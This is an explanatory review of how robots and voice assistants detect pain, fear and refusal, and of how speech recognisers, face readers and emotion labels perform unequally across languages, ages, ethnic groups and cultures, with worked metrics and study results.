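# Unequal recognition of pain, fear and refusal across languages, ages and cultures in robots and voice assistants

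## What it means for a machine to recognise pain, fear and refusal

Robots and voice assistants increasingly work close to people who may be hurt, frightened or unwilling. A harm signal is anything a person does that shows pain, fear or refusal, such as a word, a cry, a facial expression or a gesture. In harm recognition, a machine detects a harm signal and correctly interprets it as a reason to stop, slow down or get help. Researchers have found that several components these machines rely on, including speech recognisers and face readers, work less well for some languages, dialects, ages, ethnic groups and cultures than for others. The same machine may therefore be less safe for some people.

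In an invented example, a care robot lifts an 84-year-old woman from her bed into a wheelchair. Her first language is Portuguese, but the robot's software works in English. As the arm takes her weight, she says "dói-me o ombro" (my shoulder hurts). Real robots are close to making such transfers. Beijing Daily (2026), in *人形机器人展“武艺” 护理机器人亮“绝活”*, reported on a two-armed prototype that moved a man from a mock care bed to a chair at a contest in a retirement community. In *Into My Arms*, Miller, Almheiri and colleagues (2026) had a humanoid called AIREC carry a 15 kg medical mannequin from bed to wheelchair without human intervention. Earlier Japanese robots had moved real people, but a caregiver stood by to do part of the work and could hear a complaint. AIREC replayed a movement that its control policy had worked out in simulation. The inputs that Miller and colleagues list for that policy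 cover joints, forces, balance and the position of the body in the robot's arms, but not voice or face. They do not present the robot as ready for people, because its motors are too weak for a 50 kg adult and its safety is unproven.

### The recognition chain

The woman's words must pass through five stages to change what the robot does: the microphone and camera, the speech recogniser or face reader, the interpretation of its output, the decision, and the movement. Each stage receives only the previous stage's output, so errors accumulate.

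Recognition can fail because a robot's microphone or camera doesn't capture a person clearly. Motors are noisy, other people talk, and the robot's own arm may block the camera's view of a face. *PhysiOmniDuplex-Bench* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial speech-and-video services on 130 recordings from humanoid robots, with several people present. The services' character error rates, which count wrong, missing and added characters, ranged from 54% to 82%. Noise removal helped three services and made the other two worse.

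A speech recogniser built for English may turn Portuguese into unrelated English words, or output nothing. Even in English, Google and Amazon systems misrecognised short sounds such as "uh-uh" (no) and "mm-hm" (yes) in over 90% of cases, mostly by dropping or distorting them, according to the review *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*. A face reader can fail if it does not find the eyes, brows and mouth, which it must do before it can estimate action units, the numbered facial movements (such as a lowered brow) of the Facial Action Coding System.

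A machine can transcribe speech perfectly and still fail to act on it. *Learning to Assemble the Soma Cube with Legal-Action Masked DQN* (2025) describes a robot arm that stops when it hears the Korean word "meomchwo" ("stop"). The software compares each transcript with a short list of commands and allows only small differences in spelling. The English word "stop" is not on the list. People in difficulty also don't always give orders. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings* (2025) quotes an interviewee who was discussing robots that would guide residents to therapy and said that people stop "all the time" and say "I feel dizzy". The software would have to infer from this that the walk should end.

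Many newer systems leave the decision to a language model. *StretchBot* (2026) describes an assistive robot that leads stretching exercises. The model's example instructions are to end the routine if the user wants to stop or if stopping seems necessary for safety, but also to encourage a user who has not yet succeeded. A groan could plausibly trigger either response. Even when the model decides correctly, the user is not protected until the robot's arm slows, and for some robots an abrupt stop is itself dangerous.

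### Three signals that behave differently

In 2020 the International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) approved its current definition of pain as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" that accompanies, or resembles what accompanies, actual or potential tissue damage. Its notes add that words are only one of several ways to express pain. Critics had objected that the 1979 definition did not fit infants or people with dementia, who feel pain but may be unable to describe it, as *Towards harmonizing the concepts and definitions of pain* recounts. A machine may therefore have to recognise pain without words. Prkachin and Hammal (2021), in *Automated Assessment of Pain*, point out that nobody can measure the experience directly, so every assessment relies on indirect evidence, usually behaviour such as what the person reports, facial movement, wordless sounds, or the way someone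 guards an injured limb.

Fear can occur without injury and often comes before any harm, which makes it valuable as a warning. Few people say they are afraid, so observers infer fear from a tense voice, a change of face or a rigid body. Machines attempt the same inference. Speech emotion recognition classifies a speaker's emotion from the sound of the voice, sometimes with the words. Researchers can't ethically terrify volunteers, so they often use acted data (recordings of people asked to portray a state) instead of spontaneous data (recordings of people who are in it). Acted expressions can differ from real ones. In one pain experiment that Prkachin and Hammal review, participants either held an arm in ice water or pretended to be in pain. Software told genuine from faked pain correctly 88% of the time, compared with 49% for untrained observers. If acted fear differs from real fear in a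 similar way, a detector trained on actors may have learned to recognise acted fear rather than real fear.

Refusal is a person's "no" to what a machine is doing or proposes to do. Unlike pain and fear, it is an act of communication. A person can refuse while calm and comfortable, or can be in pain and still want the robot to keep lifting them. Refusal can also be indirect, as when someone says "maybe later" or "I'm tired", or turns their head. How openly people show pain, fear or refusal varies with culture. As Feng and colleagues note, a person can decline help only after an offer, so a robot that offers less help will also meet fewer refusals, and a raw count of mishandled refusals would make the robot seem better than it is.

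### Misses, false alarms and transcripts

Suppose engineers test a pain detector on ten short clips of people being lifted. The person is in pain in four of the clips, and nothing is wrong in the other six. The detector scores each clip between 0 and 1, and the robot stops if the score is 0.5 or higher. The painful clips score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the harmless ones score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. In the painful clip that scored 0.3, the person says "No, don't lift me any higher", but the speech recogniser outputs "Now lift me any higher".

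| Measure | Meaning | Result in the ten clips |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of real harm signals that the system detects | 3 of 4, or 75% |
| Miss rate | One minus recall | 1 of 4, or 25% |
| False alarm rate | Share of harmless moments that the system wrongly treats as harm signals | 1 of 6, or 17% |
| AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) | Chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing, 1.0 is perfect | 21 of 24 possible pairs, or 0.875 |
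| Word error rate | Wrong, missing and added words in a transcript, divided by the number of words spoken | 2 of 6 words, or 33% |

Engineers can reduce misses by lowering the threshold, but this can cause more false alarms. At 0.25 the detector catches all four painful clips but also stops the robot in two of the six harmless ones. AUROC stays at 0.875 at every threshold because it depends only on how the scores rank. It is a useful summary of a detector but a poor guide to how a robot with one fixed threshold will perform, especially for a group whose scores are all slightly low. Averages also hide poor performance for such a group. If the clip missed at the higher threshold shows the only Portuguese speaker, recall is 75% overall but zero for Portuguese speakers. This lowest group figure is called the worst-group performance, though one clip is far too few to establish it.

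Published figures need to be read with the same care. Prkachin and Hammal report that one early detector reached an AUROC of 0.84 on videos of adults moving an injured shoulder. That figure measures how well the detector agreed with a pain score calculated from the patients' facial movements, so a patient in pain whose face showed little would count as free of pain.

Recall is also hard to interpret without the false alarm rate. Feng and colleagues played scenes with a hazard, such as a child climbing a shelf, and scenes that called for silence, and recorded how often each service spoke up unprompted. GPT Realtime spoke in 49% of the hazard scenes, the best of the five services, but also in 66% of the scenes where it should have stayed silent. Four of the five spoke more often in the harmless scenes than in the dangerous ones, and the fifth, Doubao, spoke at nearly the same rate in both (24%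 and 22%). The clips were computer-generated and showed hazards rather than people in pain, but the results show that a system can achieve a seemingly good detection rate just by speaking often.

Word error rate is the usual measure for speech recognisers, and all the speech recognition studies in the review *The digital scribe in clinical practice* used it. It weighs every word equally. If the recogniser had output "No, don't lift we any hire", the rate would still be 33%, but the transcript would have kept the refusal. *Complete and Resilient Documentation for Operational Medical Environments Leveraging Mobile Hands-free Technology* describes a system that turns medics' speech into patient records. Missing words and wrongly transcribed negations were major causes of its errors. The records were still good despite a fairly high word error rate, because the medics had learned to repeat themselves.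 The woman in the robot's arms may also repeat herself, but each repetition takes time.

### Language, dialect, age, ethnicity and culture

The robot may miss the woman's complaint for several reasons. The recogniser may not have been trained on her language. If she switches to English, her accent may be the obstacle, as a regional or social dialect can be for a native speaker. Age changes the voice and the face. Ethnicity, membership of a group with a shared heritage, is often associated with differences in skin tone or manner of speaking. Culture, the learned habits of a community, affects whether she complains aloud. These causes need different remedies, so more Portuguese recordings will not help face-reading software that cannot locate features on an old face.

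The causes of unequal recognition often occur together in data. A team that compares students in a laboratory with residents of a care home is comparing groups that differ in age, health, and probably dialect and recording conditions. Prkachin and Hammal report that software for locating facial features performed differently on older people living independently and older people with dementia. Researchers comparing the dementia group with young adults could easily have attributed the whole gap to age. Prkachin and Hammal also observed that every pain database then in use came from western, industrial societies. Nobody can estimate the effect of culture from such data, however many faces it includes.

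Speech data have the same problem. *Decoding disparities* compared Amazon's transcripts of Black and White patients talking with home-care nurses. Error rates on filler words were higher for Black patients. The two groups also used different fillers, with "um" coming mainly from Black patients and "oh" and "uh" more often from White patients. The gap could therefore come partly from how the software handles particular sounds and partly from how it handles particular voices, and comparing group averages cannot separate the two. A cleaner design changes one factor and holds the rest constant, for example by having the same bilingual speaker make the same complaint in two languages, but few everyday recordings contain such pairs.

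### Why a body matters

A voice assistant that misses a "no" usually does something annoying or intrusive, but a robot may keep pulling on a person's arm. Even at a modest 25 centimetres per second, one extra second of pulling can move the arm farther than a stiff shoulder safely allows.

A robot takes time to stop even when it receives an ideal signal. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) studies a walking humanoid that halts when someone breaks a light beam. The beam sensor responds in 11 milliseconds, but the robot then needs 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to stop. In the worst case, the entire sequence takes about 1.1 seconds. Cutting the power is not a safe way to stop it sooner, because a two-legged robot falls over without power. A wheeled robot is less likely to topple, but if it freezes while lifting a person, it leaves her hanging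 in its arms. If she says "my shoulder hurts", the right response may be to lower her gently.

Speech recognition adds a delay before all this. The Korean-speaking arm sends audio to its recogniser in one-second pieces. The services that Feng and colleagues tested typically took 1.0 to 4.2 seconds after the end of a request to produce their first sound. Those times come from conversation, not emergency stops, but they show roughly how fast general-purpose speech systems respond.

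Robots can respond much faster to touch. In *Sub-Millisecond Reflexes for Continuous Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a robot relieved contact forces above 15 newtons in about 0.12 seconds on average. Force sensors are also attractive as a safeguard because they work the same way in every language. The caregiving robot in *Embodiment Meets Environment* (2026) makes an emergency stop when force passes a set limit, but its trial had five participants per scenario, all aged 20 to 26. An inflamed joint can hurt at forces that a healthy 20-year-old would barely notice, so a single limit may serve age groups unequally. Some robots lack this protection. *Social Humanoid* (2026) reports a median reaction time of 0.308 seconds for a robot that responds to people's movements, but its controller does not regulate contact force.

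Force is also ambiguous. In simulation, Miller and colleagues pushed at random on the chest of the carried figure to imitate spasms and other unexpected movement, and the robot learned to hold it more tightly. A tighter hold suits someone with a tremor, but a frightened person trying to push free also produces forces, and none of the policy's listed inputs would distinguish her from a person having a spasm. The missing information is in the voice and face, where recognition performance differs most between groups.

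### Component tests and full-chain tests

A component test measures one part of a system, such as a face reader on stored video. A full-chain test measures whether the whole machine responds to the person. Component tests are cheap, repeatable and safe, and they can locate a fault, but they cannot show that the machine stops. Feng and colleagues found that GPT Realtime, in one configuration, registered the start of a reply to 67.7% of spoken requests but delivered audible speech in time for only 27.8%. A test that checked only whether a reply had started would have missed most of the failures.

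A test on a real robot is not enough on its own to show that the robot reliably recognises refusal. *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* (2025) describes a robot arm with a spoken emergency stop. Its speech module detected the word "STOP" in every trial, but only three people took part. Even if the module failed for half of all speakers, there would be a one-in-eight chance that it worked for three chosen at random. The detection result also doesn't show how soon the arm stopped moving.

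Testing the full chain from perception to behaviour becomes more important as its stages merge. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (Lim and Yalçin, 2026) contrasts older designs, in which a separate controller chooses behaviour from what the sensors detect, with neural networks that connect perception directly to behaviour. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction directly into robot movements, so it has no separate pain detector to examine on its own.

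The evidence on unequal recognition comes from studies of people, laboratory tests of components, simulated robots, small trials with physical robots, and reports from systems in use. Most of it is about a single component, so it supports conclusions about that component but is only indirect evidence of what a robot would do to a person it is holding.

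## How people express and read pain and fear across cultures

A pain or fear detector learns from people's expressions, which are usually labeled by people too. Psychologists have measured for decades how well people read the expressions of strangers from other cultures, and their results give a first idea of what to expect from machines.

### The own-culture advantage

Elfenbein and Ambady (2002), in *On the universality and cultural specificity of emotion recognition*, combined 97 studies of how accurately people judge emotions within and across cultures. Judges did better than chance across cultures, but they were more accurate when the person expressing the emotion belonged to their own national, ethnic or regional group. This own-culture advantage was smaller between groups with more contact, measured by living in the same country, physical distance and telephone traffic. Members of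 majority groups judged minorities less accurately than minorities judged majorities, which is a concern for any system whose makers recruit raters mainly from the majority. For voices, Laukka and Elfenbein (2020), in *Cross-Cultural Emotion Recognition and In-Group Advantage in Vocal Expression*, combined 37 studies with speakers from 26 cultural groups and listeners from 44, and also found above-chance recognition and an own-culture advantage.

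Psychologists offer two main explanations for why people read expressions better within their own group. The motivational account holds that people try harder to understand members of their own group. The dialect account holds that each culture learns slight variations on largely shared expressions, and that outsiders miss these variations. The difference matters for machines because a program's ability to recognize expressions depends on the examples its makers give it, not on group loyalty.

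*The role of motivation and cultural dialects in the in-group advantage* (Sauter, 2013) reviews experimental support for both accounts. In one study, researchers used fake personality-test results to sort people of a single culture into groups, and this alone made them better at reading faces from their own group. In another, people from Canada and Gabon posed emotions for a friend. Their facial movements mostly matched but differed reliably in places, and the own-culture advantage was larger for the emotions whose movements differed more. In *Hemifacial differences in the in-group advantage in emotion recognition*, Elfenbein, Mandal and colleagues (2004) built whole faces from only the left or only the right half of a photograph and showed them to judges in the USA, India and Japan. The own-culture advantage was greater for the left-half faces. Simple bias against foreigners would be hard-pressed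 to explain this difference, since both versions show the same foreigner.

Sauter then tested the two accounts against each other with wordless sounds such as laughs and sighs. Thirty Dutch students heard Dutch, British and Namibian recordings of four positive emotions. They recognised the Dutch sounds better than the Namibian ones, although they could not tell where the sounds came from. In a second experiment, 29 Dutch students heard 96 sounds covering eight emotions, including fear and anger. Sauter told them that one block was Dutch and the other foreign, but each block was half Dutch and half Namibian. The real origin of a sound had a large effect on accuracy, while the announced origin had no detectable effect (p = 0.54).

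This favours the dialect account, at least for sounds. All the listeners were Dutch, so the Namibian recordings might have been harder for anyone to recognise. Sauter replies that Namibian listeners in an earlier study recognised Namibian sounds better than British ones. Motivation may still matter when group membership is obvious, as it often is from a face.

### Fear and pain in the voice

Cosme, Tavares and colleagues (2021), in *Cultural differences in vocal emotion recognition*, removed several of the usual confounds by comparing 32 university students in Portugal with 33 in Guinea-Bissau. Both groups spoke Portuguese and studied biomedical subjects. Each student heard 72 wordless sounds made by four Portuguese actors and, for each, chose one of six emotions or "other". The table gives the gaps between the groups as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical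 spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. A negative accuracy figure means the students in Guinea-Bissau did worse, and a positive time figure means they took longer.

| Emotion | Gap in accuracy (d) | Gap in response time (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Fear | −0.09 | 1.27 |
| Relief | −0.24 | 1.15 |
| Sadness | −0.60 | 1.43 |
| Amusement | −1.36 | 1.89 |
| Anger | −1.60 | 1.76 |
| Pleasure | −2.15 | 1.35 |

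Over all six emotions, the gap in accuracy was −1.82, which is very large. The two groups recognised fear about equally well, but the listeners in Guinea-Bissau took longer. A human carer who is slower to recognise fear also reacts later, but software may not have this delay because it usually spends the same time on every clip. Cosme and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't establish an own-culture advantage, because it included no sounds from Guinea-Bissau.

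Listeners also recognized fear well when the actors came from several countries. In *Cross-cultural decoding of positive and negative non-linguistic emotion vocalizations*, Laukka, Elfenbein and colleagues (2013) played sounds by actors from India, Kenya, Singapore and the USA to Swedish listeners. One experiment used 213 positive sounds and the other 214 negative ones. Each offered nine possible answers, so guessing would give 11%. Listeners chose the intended emotion for 39% of the positive sounds and 45% of the negative ones. They identified fear 57% of the time, with little difference between the actors' countries, but a combined category of distress and pain only 33% of the time. They often heard Indian and Kenyan distress as sadness, and Singaporean and American distress as fear. There were no Swedish sounds for comparison, so we can't tell how much of this was due to culture.

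There is less evidence on pain cries alone. Cosme and colleagues describe a study in which listeners in ten cultures matched sounds made by native English speakers to short descriptions of situations. Listeners in several cultures recognised pain above chance, but they had the descriptions to help them and heard only English speakers. Laukka and colleagues also told their actors to avoid real words such as "no" and conventional cries such as "ouch". This made the sounds comparable, but it removed some of the clearest signals of harm a person can give, which are also among the most dependent on language.

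### Pain in the face

In the United States, clinicians underestimate and undertreat pain in Black patients and in women, even though they use standard rating scales. In *How Pain-Related Facial Expressions Are Evaluated*, Dildine, Amir and colleagues (2023) tested whether this bias begins when people read facial expressions. In four online studies, they showed each participant computer-generated faces from only one group (Black men, Black women, White men or White women). All the faces made the same pain movements, at twelve intensities. Participants saw pain in about half the trials. The race and gender of the face had no consistent effect on whether they saw pain or how much they saw, and neither did sharing a race or gender with the face.

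Earlier experiments had found bias in both directions, with some observers seeing less pain in Black faces and others more. The null result suggests only that people judge the same facial movements alike when they see them without context. Clinicians see real patients, whose faces may move differently, and already hold beliefs about them. Dildine and colleagues also took their set of movements from research mostly on White and Western people, and collected part of their data during the 2020 protests, when Black suffering was constantly in the American news.

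In the fifth study, Dildine and colleagues mixed pain faces with faces showing six emotions or none, and asked 189 participants to label each face from the full list. Participants now called the pain faces "pain" on just 7.2% of trials and "anger" on 70%. A robot that made the same mistake might try to calm down a person it was hurting when it should let go of her arm.

Culture seems to matter less for what people think pain looks like. In *Distinct facial expressions represent pain and pleasure across cultures*, Chen, Crivelli and colleagues (2018) asked 40 White European and 40 Chinese observers to classify 3,600 animated faces each, with movements chosen at random by software, as pain, orgasm or something else. Based on these choices, both groups associated pain with a lowered brow, raised cheeks, a wrinkled nose, a raised upper lip and stretched lips, and the researchers found no movement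 specific to one culture.

These are mental pictures, however, and nobody in the experiment was in pain. Chen and colleagues also compared the pictures with studies of real faces, but had enough data only for Westerners. Real expressions of pain and orgasm shared several movements, including a lowered brow and closed eyes, that the mental pictures of the two did not share. Real faces could therefore be harder for a detector to classify if it was trained on what people imagine pain to look like.

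People who share expectations about pain may still show it unequally. Display rules are a community's learned norms about when, to whom and how strongly its members may show a feeling. Sauter lists them among the likely sources of dialects. They can also leave a program with little to detect. Engineers can teach a program an unfamiliar form of expression by giving it more examples, but this may not help if someone has learned to keep a straight face. In experiments by Dildine and colleagues, facial expressions at less than half strength were less likely to look pained to any viewer. The researchers also suggest that some patients may change how they express pain to avoid being stereotyped, for example as seeking drugs.

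### How much is universal

Universalists hold that evolution gave all humans the same basic expressions. Their best evidence comes from people with little outside contact. In a study that Cosme and colleagues review, English listeners and Himba semi-nomads from Namibia heard each other's wordless sounds. Both groups recognised anger, disgust, fear, sadness, surprise and amusement above chance. Universalists can also explain why people recognise unpleasant emotions best across cultures. A cry of fear warns everyone nearby, so it is more useful if outsiders understand it, whereas expressions of pleasure mostly help bond people who already know each other. The near-equal scores for fear in Portugal and Guinea-Bissau fit this account, though the large gap for anger does not.

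The case for cultural learning is strongest where researchers give participants less help. When another team asked listeners to name the emotions in English sounds in their own words, Himba listeners did better than chance only for amusement, while Americans did so for all nine emotions. Cosme and colleagues object that the two groups also differed in schooling and language. *Representations of facial expressions since Darwin* gives further evidence from faces. It describes an experiment with 15 European and 15 Chinese observers that used the same random-movement method as the pain study. It reports that Europeans associated each of six emotions with its own set of muscles, while the Chinese observers' sets overlapped between emotions. Europeans relied more on the mouth, and Chinese observers more on the eyes.

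Gosetti and Jack (2026) offer a way to reconcile the two sides in *Data-driven psychophysical methods to diversify SIAs and address bias*. In models of more than 60 emotions from Western and East Asian participants, their group found four shared patterns of movement, modified by cultural "accents". The shared patterns mainly show whether a feeling is good or bad and how intense it is. If that is right, a robot could use them to notice that something is badly wrong and slow down, but it would need local examples to tell fear from surprise.

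Above-chance recognition is a weak basis for a safety claim. The Swedish listeners identified distress 33% of the time, three times the rate expected by chance, but still missed about two-thirds of the distress sounds.

### What forced choices and acting do to the results

Most of these experiments are forced-choice tests, in which participants pick from a list, and the options on the list affect the score. Dildine and colleagues' participants saw pain about half the time when their first choice was between "pain" and "no pain", but almost never when they had nine options. Laukka and colleagues kept positive and negative sounds in separate experiments, so none of their listeners could mistake a groan of pain for one of pleasure, a mistake a care robot could make.

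People can also score well by overusing one answer. To correct for this, researchers calculate an unbiased hit rate, which multiplies the share of real cases that a participant labels correctly by the share of that participant's uses of the label that are correct. In the fifth pain study, these shares were 7.2% and 18.8%, which gives an unbiased hit rate of about 1.4%. By this measure, participants recognised pain no better than if they had guessed at random.

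Acting can distort results. Actors who portray a textbook version of fear may make it easier to recognise everywhere, so that it looks more universal than it is, while actors who draw on local stereotypes may exaggerate the differences between cultures. Cosme and colleagues suspect that their untrained actors used stereotyped crying for sadness. Processing the recordings can also distort results. Laukka and colleagues evened out the loudness of sounds that had ranged from whispers to screams, and loudness is probably one of the cues that would alert a nurse in the next room.

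In emotion recognition tests that use actors, the correct answer is the emotion the experimenter asked the actor to portray. According to *Infusing Context Into Emotion Perception Impacts Emotion Decoding Accuracy*, research of this kind has defined an error as choosing the wrong label for the expression shown. A camera in a care home records people who haven't been told what to express, so someone has to decide afterwards what they felt.

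### The labelling problem

Hired raters usually label the recordings used to train programs to recognise emotion. Suppose 100 recordings show people who really are afraid, and raters from another culture label 80 of them "fear" and 20 "surprise". Engineers train a program on labels like these and test it against the same raters' judgements. If the program copies the raters perfectly, it will score 100% recall for fear, although its true recall is 80%. The test counts the raters' mistakes as correct answers, and nobody can find those mistakes by studying the labels alone.

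In *Effect of observer's cultural background and masking condition of target face* (Nagata and Okajima, 2024), 13 Japanese and 4 Chinese participants relabeled 98 mostly Western faces from a widely used training set. Their majority label matched the existing one for about 75% of the faces, and they often saw "surprise" where the old label was "fear". Culture may not explain all of the disagreement, because individuals in both groups departed from their own group's majority about a quarter of the time. Nagata and Okajima also call the original ten raters "Western" for simplicity, and no one knows what the people in the photographs felt.

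Majority voting hides how close these decisions can be. One face in the set received five votes for fear, four for surprise and one for happiness, so a program trained on majority labels learns it as fear. If one rater had switched from fear to surprise, the program would have learned surprise, and a robot designed to stop only for fear would not have stopped for that expression. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) reports large differences even within a fairly uniform group of people labelling emotions in text. It recommends keeping every rater's answers, because nobody can look for cultural differences in the combined label alone.

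For speech, the survey *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) concludes that labels become less reliable as the cultural distance between rater and speaker grows, partly because raters mistake normal features of a dialect for errors. One response is to recruit raters from the speaker's own community, as Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) did for tweets in African American English in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*. Measured against these raters' labels, a popular emotion classifier wrongly found anger in 60% of the non-angry tweets with many features of the dialect, compared with 25% for general American English. Like the classifier, outside raters were influenced more than insiders by profanity common in the dialect, so testing the software only against outsiders' labels could have hidden part of the problem. The study concerns written text, so its percentages do not apply to voices.

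Even raters from a person's own culture can't see pain that the person hides. A few people also can't speak for a whole community, as Dorn and colleagues concede about their own three insiders. A single national standard has limits too. In *CULEMO* (2025), at least five native speakers per country labeled the emotions in 400 described events. The majority labels from India differed from those of other countries, but so few raters can hardly represent every language and region of India.

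Self-report, a person's own account of what they feel, doesn't rely on an outside observer. For pain, it is the closest available evidence of the experience itself. But people with advanced dementia often can't give it, and a norm against complaining can lower spoken pain scores as easily as it can suppress facial expressions. Self-reports also tend to come after the event, while a robot must identify the second when the pain began.

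When researchers apply a known stimulus, such as ice water on the arm, they know when it occurred without relying on anyone's culturally shaped interpretation, but they don't know how much pain the person feels. Dildine and colleagues cite evidence that Black participants experience more pain in laboratory tests, so treating equal stimuli as equal pain could introduce a new bias. For acted fear, the only known stimulus is the instruction to the actor.

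The most defensible label for pain in adults who can speak is therefore their own report, with a known stimulus to mark the time. For people who cannot report, developers need several raters who share the person's culture and preferably know the person, and should store every rater's vote. When the standards disagree about a recording, training the robot to pause is safer, though it causes more false alarms.

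## Tests of pain detection from faces of different ages and ethnicities

Developers train most video-based pain detectors to reproduce a score that human coders work out from facial movements, not the pain people report. Researchers who tested such software on different groups found that its performance differed between them at several stages, from finding the face to judging its expression. Nearly all of these tests ran individual components on stored images or video, without a robot.

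### From facial movements to a pain score

The usual score is the Prkachin and Solomon Pain Intensity index (PSPI), which combines six action units:

PSPI = AU4 + max(AU6, AU7) + max(AU9, AU10) + AU43

Coders rate each unit from 0 (absent) to 5 (as strong as possible), except AU43, closed eyes, which is either 0 or 1. The total runs from 0 to 16. "Max" means that only the stronger unit of a pair counts, because the two movements are closely related. For example, AU6 and AU7 both tighten the area around the eye. A face with a lowered brow (3), raised cheeks (2), tightened eyelids (4), a slightly wrinkled nose (1), a still upper lip (0) and closed eyes (1) scores 3 + max(2, 4) + max(1, 0) + 1 = 9.

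Software can calculate the same sum, but only from the movements it detects. In *Automatic Coding of Facial Expressions of Pain*, Lautenbacher, Hassan and colleagues (2022) compared a commercial program, FaceReader 7, with certified human coders. They filmed 40 German adults while a device heated each person's leg to 3°C above that person's pain threshold. The last column of the table gives FaceReader's recall, measured against the coders' judgements.

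| Action unit | Strength in the example face | PSPI if software misses this unit | FaceReader 7 recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AU4, lowered brow | 3 | 6 | 63% |
| AU6, raised cheeks | 2 | 9 | 15% |
| AU7, tightened eyelids | 4 | 7 | 36% |
| AU9, wrinkled nose | 1 | 8 | 32% |
| AU10, raised upper lip | 0 | 9 (nothing to miss) | 27% |
| AU43, closed eyes | 1 | 8 | 71% |

If the software misses the raised cheeks, the score here stays the same because the eyelids count instead. If it misses both, the score drops to 5, still well above 0. But a faint expression can drop to 0. A face whose only movement is tightened eyelids at strength 2 scores 2, or 0 if the software misses that movement. Green, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Fairness of Machine Learning Algorithms for Pain Detection*, count any score above 0 as pain, and in the dataset they use, 63% of the video frames with pain have a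 score of only 1 or 2.

FaceReader's average recall over all 20 units in the German test was 36%, compared with about 75% in earlier tests on emotions posed mostly by young actors. The German sample was also favourable, since Lautenbacher and colleagues left out 44 of the original 126 volunteers because their faces did not respond reliably to the heat.

Many newer detectors estimate pain directly from the image, without using action units. Those trained on PSPI labels still inherit the gaps in PSPI, which leaves out mouth opening. *Computer Mediated Automatic Detection of Pain-Related Behavior* (Prkachin and Hammal, 2021) lists mouth opening among the movements that reliably accompany pain. *Classification of elderly pain severity from automated video clip facial action unit* (Gomutbutra, Kittisares and colleagues, 2022) cites evidence that older people with dementia move the mouth more than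 the upper face. A detector that reproduced PSPI perfectly might therefore still underrate their pain.

### The people in the standard datasets

The UNBC-McMaster Shoulder Pain Expression Archive contains 200 videos of 25 people moving an injured shoulder and a healthy one. By 2019, about 41% of the published work on automatic pain assessment had used it. Prkachin and Hammal point out that 25 people are far too few, since research on action units suggests that detectors keep improving until the training data includes about 60 people. The share of women is also uncertain. Prkachin and Hammal give it as 66%, while Green and colleagues, who labelled gender by looking at the images, counted 13 women and 12 men.

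BioVid, another common dataset, shows about 90 healthy adults aged 20 to 65 experiencing painful heat. Its labels record the temperature of the stimulus, not the facial expression. Neither dataset represents nursing home residents, whose average age in Canada is over 83. Developers train software to recognize the action units using datasets of even younger people. BP4D, one of the best known, covers ages 18 to 29.

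A dataset from the University of Regina in Canada fills part of the gap with videos of 102 older adults, with and without dementia, filmed at rest and during movements that could hurt. Ethics rules prevent the researchers from sharing it, and it has too little ethnic variety for a comparison between groups.

These limits make published accuracy a poor guide to performance on new people. *Potential applications of artificial intelligence in pain management* (Viderman, Kalikanov and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 47 studies, many of which reported accuracies above 85% or 90%. Samples were often small or homogeneous, and few studies included tests in real conditions. How researchers divide their data can also raise the reported accuracy. The best model in the study by Green and colleagues was 98% accurate, but frames of the same 25 people appeared in both the training and the test data. A model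 can do well on such a test partly by learning what each person looks like at rest.

### SynPain and the faces that FaceReader could not find

Because there were so few real faces to test on, Taati, Muzammil and colleagues (2025) used a commercial image generator to create *SynPain*, a set of 10,710 pictures in 5,355 pairs. Each pair shows one invented person, first with a neutral face and then either in pain or doing something harmless such as laughing or talking. The people are aged 20 to 35 or 75 to 93 and belong to five groups: Black, White, Middle Eastern, South Asian and East Asian. Some prompts described the person simply as "in pain", and others described movements such as a lowered brow. The set cost less than $800.

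Taati and colleagues ran a newer version of FaceReader, 9.1, and a pain model on the images. Taati and some of the same colleagues had earlier trained the pain model on real people from the UNBC-McMaster and Regina datasets. This model compares each face with a neutral picture of the same person.

| Group | No face found by FaceReader, neutral images | No face found by FaceReader, pain images | Pain model AUROC, young faces | Pain model AUROC, old faces | Pain model AUROC, all |
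|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 3.7% | 29.9% | 0.718 | 0.671 | 0.697 |
| South Asian | 2.3% | 17.1% | 0.654 | 0.690 | 0.667 |
| Middle Eastern | 0.1% | 7.9% | 0.750 | 0.692 | 0.721 |
| White | 0.0% | 3.6% | 0.740 | 0.656 | 0.690 |
| East Asian | 0.0% | 3.3% | 0.779 | 0.623 | 0.708 |

FaceReader found no face in 29.9% of the images of Black people in pain, compared with 3.6% for White people, so it could not analyse the expressions in those images. Even if every later stage worked perfectly, a system that depended on FaceReader could detect pain in at most about 70% of the images of Black people and 96% of those of White people.

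The failures also varied with age and sex. Across all expressions, FaceReader missed 6.8% of old faces and 1.2% of young ones, and 18.8% of Black men's faces compared with 4.8% of Black women's. Taati and colleagues attribute the ethnic differences to skin tone, and the difficulty with pain to the shortage of pained faces in public datasets. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers compared ethnic groups and did not vary skin tone separately.

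A second program, Py-Feat, detected the faces with an average confidence above 0.99, so it seems the images could be processed. A developer might therefore remove much of this gap by changing the face detector and leaving the pain model as it is.

When the software fails to find a face, it returns no score, so the robot can at least detect the failure. Its designers must decide what it should do next. If the robot carries on, it will miss more pain in Black people than in White people. If it pauses, it will interrupt Black people needlessly more often, since FaceReader also failed to find 3.7% of neutral Black faces and almost no neutral White ones. Pausing is safer while the robot is lifting someone, but it does not treat the two groups equally.

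### The age gap in the pain model

The pain model showed no such disadvantage for Black faces, with an AUROC of 0.697 compared with 0.690 for White faces. Age made more difference, as the model reached 0.729 on young faces and 0.663 on old ones. The age gap was widest for East Asian faces (0.779 for young faces and 0.623 for old ones, the lowest score in the table). Among South Asian faces, the model scored higher on old faces than on young ones.

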